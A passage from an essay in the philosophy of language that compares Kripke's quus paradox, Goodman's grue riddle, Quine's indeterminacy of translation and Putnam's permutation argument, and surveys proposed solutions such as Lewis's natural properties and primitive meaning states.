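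The same handout treats the normative difference between Quine and the sceptic as superficial. When Quine says that there is no good scientific reason to prefer one manual to another, he too is talking about what people have reason to do. But he means a translator's reasons for choosing a manual. A speaker faced with 68 + 57 wants to know which answer agrees with what she meant, not which manual to choose. She would have that question even if nobody ever translated her words.

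### Indeterminacy at home

Quine applies his thesis to a speaker's own language. He suggests translating an English sentence into a foreign language by one manual, then translating the result back by a rival manual. This yields a perverse translation of English into English. If both manuals fit everyone's dispositions, so does the perverse translation, and no fact makes it worse than the normal practice of translating each sentence as itself.

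John Searle and Blackburn reject this because they think speakers have a special authority about what they mean. Hossein Khani sets out both objections in *Quine and First-Person Authority*. Searle says that if Quine's argument were valid, there would be no difference "for me" between meaning rabbit and meaning rabbit stage. He says he knows from his own case that there is a difference, and concludes that behaviourism is false. Blackburn would accept indeterminacy for translation but not for what he himself means. He allows that it may affect a "bleak physicalistic outsider" who studies him, but says he knows what he means when he says that rabbits are good to eat.

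Hossein Khani answers that Quine can neither accept that English words have determinate meanings for English speakers nor give up behaviourism. If English words have determinate meanings for their speakers, then presumably foreign words do too. The linguist would then have facts about meaning to discover and would lack only evidence, as Chomsky said. Giving up behaviourism would damage Quine's position just as much, because he would have to allow facts about meaning over and above the physical ones. He also never promised to preserve the ordinary notion of meaning, which he was trying to discredit.

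These replies explain why Quine could not accept the proposed repairs, but they are unlikely to persuade Searle, who is more certain of what he means than of Quine's view of science. Hossein Khani agrees that Quine needs to explain how a speaker's relation to her own words differs from a translator's. Peter Hylton had tried to do so using the idea that speaking a language is just having certain dispositions. Hossein Khani rejects this explanation and proposes one based on P. F. Strawson and Wittgenstein, which is neutral on whether there are facts about determinate meaning.

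The reply "But I know what I mean" has less force against Kripke's sceptic than against Quine, because the sceptic asks about the speaker's knowledge of her own meaning from the start. Quine reaches the first person only at the end, by way of a translation out of English and back. Gary Ebbs draws a similar contrast, calling Kripke's scepticism *dialectical* and Quine's *scientific*. A dialectical sceptic starts from what speakers themselves take meaning to be and argues that they cannot vindicate that view. A scientific sceptic starts from science and finds no place in it for determinate meanings.

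Ebbs wants to resist both kinds. According to Indiana University's summary of his book *Rule-Following and Realism*, two assumptions hinder our understanding of meaning. One is that nobody can make an objective assertion without grasping truth conditions that hold independently of us, and the other is that only science can identify what is real. He proposes examining meaning from the point of view of participants in a shared language. This seems to challenge Quine, who assumes the authority of science, more directly than it challenges a sceptic who claims to start from the participants' own beliefs.

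### Two senses of "determine"

In 1997 Scott Soames argued that Kripke and Quine make the same mistake. Both maintain that what people mean is not determined by *non-intentional* facts, facts that one can state without mentioning meanings, beliefs or intentions. Soames thinks they shift between two senses of "determine".

Some facts determine another in the epistemic sense if anyone who knew them could deduce it without further observation. They determine it in the metaphysical sense if the other fact holds in every possible world where they hold, whether or not anyone could deduce it. Soames's example "I own a blue car", which Byrne quotes, shows how much the two senses can differ. Nobody could deduce this sentence from the truths of physics, because nobody can define owning a car in the vocabulary of physics. Yet it is natural to think that a world with the same physical history as ours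 would contain the same cars and the same owners.

Soames grants that nobody could deduce from a speaker's dispositions that she means plus. But this is a reason to deny that she means it only if facts about meaning have to be deducible in this way, and he sees no reason to think they do. In the metaphysical sense, he accepts that non-intentional facts must settle what she means if she means anything, but he thinks nobody has shown that they fail to. So neither sense supports both steps of the argument.

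Byrne doubts that this captures what Quine meant, since Quine had no use for the notions of necessity and a priori knowledge that define the two senses. If a failure of deduction were enough for indeterminacy, cars and colours would be as indeterminate as meanings, and Quine surely intended something more specific. Byrne thinks Soames should have taken the behaviourist version of the argument more seriously.

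Pinto defends Kripke and leaves Quine's argument aside. He argues that Kripke's two demands are conditions on a single answer, so a candidate fact must meet both. Soames had proposed a richer set of dispositions, including dispositions to check one's work, insist on a single answer and seek agreement with others. Pinto objects that these still describe only what the speaker would do. He also argues that dispositions could settle her meaning in every possible world only if something like a definition connected the two. This last claim is doubtful, because many philosophers, including Kripke, hold that water is H₂O in every possible world, although no one could have learned this from a definition of "water".

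Boghossian offers a better reply. He agrees with Soames that Kripke failed to separate the two senses, but thinks the objection from finitude works in the metaphysical one. If a speaker has no dispositions concerning inaccessible numbers, her dispositions cannot settle which answers would be correct for them, whatever anyone can deduce. He concludes only that if naturalistic facts alone fix what people mean, then what they mean is indeterminate, which is a weaker conclusion than Kripke's. Quine accepted both halves of that conditional, while Boghossian takes it as a reason to doubt that meaning is purely naturalistic.

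## Whether the three problems have one solution

Kripke called the paradox "the most radical and original sceptical problem that philosophy has seen to date", yet he compared it with the work of Quine, Goodman and Hume. In *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language*, Humphrey finds it hard to accept both the claim of originality and the comparison. Kripke had read Goodman before he found the paradox in Wittgenstein, and Humphrey thinks he saddled Wittgenstein with "a hybrid scepticism drawn from Hume and Goodman".

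The objection is fair about how Kripke built his example, since he defined quus in much the same way that Goodman defined grue. But Goodman never used grue to ask what anyone meant by "green". Whether the problems are the same also matters more than who thought of them first. If they are the same, a solution to any one of them should solve the others.

### Entrenchment and past use

Goodman answered his riddle with entrenchment. He considers only hypotheses that have some positive instances, no known counterexamples and some cases left to check. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" both qualify. When two such hypotheses conflict, he prefers the one whose predicates have a much longer record in past predictions. The record belongs to the extension and not to the word, so a new word for exactly the things we call "green" would be well entrenched immediately.

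Philosophers often complain that a predicate's history of use is too accidental to support a theory of induction. Dorst traces Goodman's confidence in that history to a 1960 exchange with S. F. Barker and Peter Achinstein. They had proposed that projectible predicates are those that a single picture can represent. A painter can represent every green thing with green paint, but needs both green and blue for grue things. Goodman replied that black and white hatching could represent grue in a single picture. To exclude the hatching, Barker and Achinstein would have to insist on the customary ways of representing colours, and then they might as well appeal to custom directly. Goodman seems to have thought he could answer any rival criterion in the same way.

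Dorst applies the same method to entrenchment. To find out which predicates are entrenched, a speaker must know which extension other people have been using when they say "green". They taught her the word by pointing at grass and Christmas trees, but everything they pointed at was grue as well as green. They could describe the extension to her, but she would need to know how they use the words in the description. She might assume that they share her natural sense of which things are alike, but Goodman denies that green things have any distinguishing feature that such a sense could detect.

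She could instead prefer the predicates that she has used most herself. Dorst thinks this makes matters worse. With other people, her difficulty was finding out which extension they had used. But if only a history of use distinguishes green from grue, nothing could have made it true that she herself was using one and not the other, because a history of use must be a history of using something in particular. This is Kripke's problem, and Dorst concludes that Goodman's riddle is a special case of it. Anyone who assumed an answer to the sceptic and then posed the riddle would be treating the general problem as solved but one case of it as open.

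Goodman could reply that every inquiry has to treat something as clear, and that what people's words apply to is clear enough. Dorst answers that Goodman can't treat it as clear when his own arguments put it in doubt. Goodman could also say that he only denied a *general* difference between projectible predicates and the rest, which leaves room for a difference between "green" and "grue". But his arguments against rival criteria were about those two predicates.

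Dorst is less sure that Goodman has shown that green and grue share all their features. The same reinterpretation of every proposed difference would seem to work for any two things, which would mean that no two things differ. Perhaps green and grue differ in a way that nobody can put into words, although Goodman would have called that idea confused.

However, anyone can state a difference between "green" and "grue", since after t, green things are not grue. Goodman needs this difference to state the riddle. He argued that no such difference explains why "green" is the better word to use in predictions, which is a much weaker claim than that there is no difference.

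Dorst seems right that entrenchment depends on an answer to the sceptic, but it doesn't follow that the riddle is a case of the sceptic's problem. Dorst expects that whatever fact lets a speaker mean green and not grue would also separate the projectible predicates from the others. However, philosophers use the word "grue" to mean grue. An answer to the sceptic has to explain this too, and it would still leave "grue" useless for predicting the colour of emeralds.

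### Agreement within a community

The solution that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein also relies on what people have done. Kripke's Wittgenstein concedes that no fact about a speaker makes it true that she means plus, but holds that other people are entitled to say she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy sums, and if her mistakes look like slips in a familiar procedure and not like "5". This practice is useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to buy five apples and needs a grocer who counts the way she does. But on this solution it makes no sense to say that a person considered in isolation means anything by her words.

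Dorst's objection to entrenchment does not apply here. One can check whether two people agree about 68 + 57 by comparing their answers, without knowing the extension of "+". However, their agreement settles nothing about sums that nobody has done. Boghossian and others raise a deeper objection, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If there are right and wrong occasions for saying "She means addition", then a rule governs the use of that sentence. The sceptic can ask what makes it this rule rather than one that changes at some later date.

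Kripke's and Goodman's solutions don't solve each other's problems. A community's agreement in calling grass "green", which Kripke appeals to, gives us no reason to expect grass to be green next year. Goodman appeals to a word's record of past use, but the long record of "plus" doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, who asks whether the word meant plus or quus in those past uses.

In *Kripkenstein*, a short conference paper, Liu denies that the three problems are the same and distinguishes Kripke's from Quine's by what a community could detect. A community that expects "125" can catch a member who answers "5". Liu imagines a community that also requires its members to follow one of Quine's rival translation manuals. It could not catch a member who followed the other manual, because both fit all the same behaviour. This contrast is clear for the original quus function but much less clear for similar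 functions that differ from addition only for numbers too large for anyone to add.

### Putnam's permutation argument

Kowalenko proposes a different kind of unity: Goodman's riddle and Kripke's paradox are both instances of a problem that Putnam raised about reference. His illustration begins with three people of different heights. Joe is the tallest and Carol the shortest, with Peter in between, so three sentences of the form "X is taller than Y" are true of them. The same three sentences are also true when "Joe" refers to Everest, "Peter" to Kilimanjaro and "Carol" to Mont Blanc, and "taller" means higher.

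Putnam's argument doesn't need new objects. Suppose Joe is taller than Peter, and Peter is taller than Carol. Now let "Joe" refer to Carol, "Carol" refer to Joe, and "is taller than" refer to the relation of being shorter. "Joe is taller than Peter" is still true, because Carol is shorter than Peter. "Peter is taller than Carol" and "Joe is taller than Carol" also stay true, and "Carol is taller than Joe" stays false. In general, one can swap objects in any way, let each name refer to the swapped object, and let each predicate apply to the swapped versions of whatever it applied to before. The changes cancel out in every sentence, so no list of true sentences determines what the words refer to.

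Kowalenko holds that grue and quus come from the same manoeuvre. To bring out the likeness, he alters quus and gives it a partner, *quinus*:

| | Both numbers below 57 | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| x quus y | x + y | x − y |
| x quinus y | x − y | x + y |

(His own definitions leave out pairs such as 3 and 60, with one number on each side of the limit. "Otherwise" includes them.)

On these definitions, 68 quus 57 is 11 and 68 quinus 57 is 125. Someone who grew up with quus and quinus would define plus as quus for small numbers and quinus for the rest, and minus as quinus for small numbers and quus for the rest. Each pair can be defined from the other by formulas of the same form, just as green and blue can be defined from grue and bleen, and vice versa.

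Kripke's original quus is not related to plus and minus in this way. It gives 5 for 68 and 57 and also for 70 and 60, so nobody could recover from it the sums, 125 and 130, or the differences, 11 and 10. One can invent a partner function that gives 5 for small numbers and the sum otherwise, but then a function whose value is always 5 takes the place of minus. The sceptic does not need a partner anyway, since his hypothesis only has to fit the sums that the speaker has done.

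A more serious difficulty is that Putnam's permutations preserve every sentence's truth value, whereas reading "+" as quus does not. If "+" means quus and the other symbols keep their usual meanings, "68 + 57 = 125" is false on either definition of quus.

A permutation that swaps the numbers 5 and 125 makes the numeral "125" refer to 5 and "5" refer to 125. If the reference of "+" changes to match, "+" refers to a function that takes 68 and 57 to 5, as Kripke's quus does. But "68 + 57 = 125" remains true, because "125" now refers to 5, so a speaker who writes "125" has still given the right answer. The same holds for any other permutation, so none supports the Kripkean sceptic's claim that she should have written "5".

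Kowalenko insists that the reinterpretation must cover the whole language, and the sceptic does begin to extend it when he rereads "count" as "quount". But if the sceptic reinterpreted the whole language, he would have to give up his claim about what the speaker should write. His position would then be closer to that of Quine's linguist, who adjusts her whole translation manual.

Bob Hale and Crispin Wright, whom Kowalenko quotes, find the permutation argument striking but think that reassigning referents has little to do with "real interpretation", which specifies what a speaker's sentences mean. Kowalenko replies that meanings can be permuted as well as referents, because the swap affects nothing that people experience, say or do.

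A similar difficulty arises for grue. Sydney Shoemaker imagined a speaker whose whole language is grue-like. After time t, she looks at an emerald and finds no reason to stop calling it "grue", while her neighbour finds no reason to stop calling it "green". They can't agree on whose prediction has failed. Shoemaker concluded that her word "grue" no longer expresses the concept in Goodman's riddle, because the riddle requires two conflicting predictions.

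Kowalenko replies that it doesn't matter what the two speakers think. Each will believe that her own prediction came true, but an emerald cannot be both green and blue after t, so they cannot both be right. He adds that the grue-speaker could use Shoemaker's argument to keep "green" out of *her* language, so the argument favours neither speaker.

The first reply works only if "green" and "blue" keep their usual meanings. But then the two hypotheses about emeralds cannot both be true, and replacing "green" with "grue" is not a permutation of Putnam's kind. If the whole language changes instead, every sentence keeps its truth value, but the speakers no longer disagree about any emerald. Kowalenko needs truth values to stay the same and the predictions to conflict, and it is hard to see how both conditions can be met.

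He also gives a practical warning, independent of his main claim, that philosophers often answer one of these problems by assuming an answer to another. Ruth Millikan, for example, assumes in her biological theory of meaning that there are natural properties of a kind that would exclude grue. This is circular if the problems are one, but only incomplete if they are separate.

### Which problems each answer would solve

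In reply to Goodman, Quine suggested that people share innate standards of similarity, which group green things together, and that natural selection has favoured standards that lead to true predictions. Goodman objected that before t, a creature that expected grue things would have done just as well as one that expected green things, so selection could not have favoured either.

Quine may be right that inborn standards of similarity lead us to expect green emeralds rather than grue ones. But these standards are a kind of disposition, so they face the same objections as other dispositional answers to Kripke's sceptic. They also wouldn't settle whether to translate a word as "rabbit" or "rabbit stage", since rabbits and rabbit stages always appear together. Quine thought he could explain induction this way and still deny that there are facts about correct translation. If he was consistent,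 Goodman's riddle can be solved even if translation remains indeterminate.

David Lewis's theory of *natural* properties applies more widely. In 1983 he proposed that some properties are objectively better than others at grouping things that are really alike. "Natural" in this sense is the opposite of "arbitrary" or, in Lewis's word, "gerrymandered", rather than of "artificial", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* explains. If a speaker's use of a word fits several meanings, the more natural ones are more eligible. Green is therefore a better candidate than grue, and addition is better than quaddition, which Lewis calls "worse by a disjunction". *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that the usual summary of his view, "meaning = use plus naturalness", is at best a rule of thumb.

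Lewis also uses natural properties in his account of laws of nature, so they might explain why "green" is projectible. They could rule out Putnam's strange reassignments of reference, and perhaps undetached rabbit parts too. If all these problems have a single solution, it is probably Lewis's theory of natural properties.

But Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that fits both the properties in scientific laws and a mathematical function such as addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a speaker ordinarily knows what she means without comparing how natural the candidates are. Putnam also objected that causal theories of reference only add more sentences to our account of the world, and that a permutation can reinterpret the words in those sentences as well. Kowalenko applies the same objection to Lewis's theory. Critics reply that this begs the question, since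 on these theories causes or natural properties fix reference, not anyone's sentences about them.

James Shaw has a more modest proposal, which Verheggen summarises in her introduction to *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. He says that the speaker meant addition because addition is the most regular continuation of the core of good answers that she and others have given. Unlike Lewis, he uses only the ordinary notion of regularity. This may be enough to settle what people count as meaning addition. It would not satisfy Goodman, who wants to know why what *we* call regular should be a better guide to unexamined emeralds than what a grue-speaker calls regular.

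Another answer is that meaning plus is a primitive state, which nobody can explain in terms of behaviour, experience or anything else. In his book Kripke calls this answer "desperate" and says it leaves the state "completely mysterious". He also doubts that a finite mind could contain a state that rules out every quus-like interpretation. Yet Reinikainen (2024), in *Kripke against Kripkenstein*, argues that Kripke himself leaned towards this answer. The evidence is a handful of asides. In one, Kripke says that the primitive view "often sounds rather good to me", and in another he distrusts the strategy behind the community answer. He warned that he spoke for himself only in such asides, so they are evidence that he sympathised with the view, but hardly that he had settled on it.

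Reinikainen applies the idea to names. Suppose that "Kripnam" refers to Kripke until some moment and to Putnam afterwards. When someone gave the baby the name "Kripke", what made it refer to Kripke and not to Kripnam? The causal history of the name does not settle this, because it leads back to both. On the primitive view, the person intended to name Kripke, and that intention needs no further explanation.

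If there are primitive states of meaning something by a word, they answer Kripke's sceptic. They also give Quine's linguists a fact to be right or wrong about, so Quine could not accept them. But they don't solve Goodman's problem, since a person could just as well be in the primitive state of meaning grue.

### From the right extension to an "ought"

If Lewis is right that "+" refers to addition because addition is the more natural function, then "125" is the correct answer, given what the speaker meant. Kripke also wanted the fact about meaning to show how she is justified in giving that answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by Merino-Rajme that Lewis's theory fails to do this even if it picks out the right extension. This seems plausible, since the naturalness of addition is not the speaker's reason for writing "125", and she may never have heard of naturalness.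 Shaw leaves the normative part of the challenge aside. A primitive state could include directions for every sum, but only because its defenders stipulate that it does.

Goodman's problem has a parallel gap. Dorst considers a bare list of all the projectible predicates, most of which one could copy from a dictionary. The list would include "green" and leave out "grue", but nobody could learn from it why green is the safer prediction.

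Hannah Ginsborg starts from the "ought" instead. According to Verheggen, she holds that speakers can know that "125" is the right way to go on from their earlier answers without knowing what, if anything, they meant by "+". Alexander Miller objects that this does not answer the sceptic on either the usual reading of the challenge or Ginsborg's. Even if Ginsborg is right about sums, her answer would not carry over to emeralds, because their colour does not depend on anyone's sense of how to go on.
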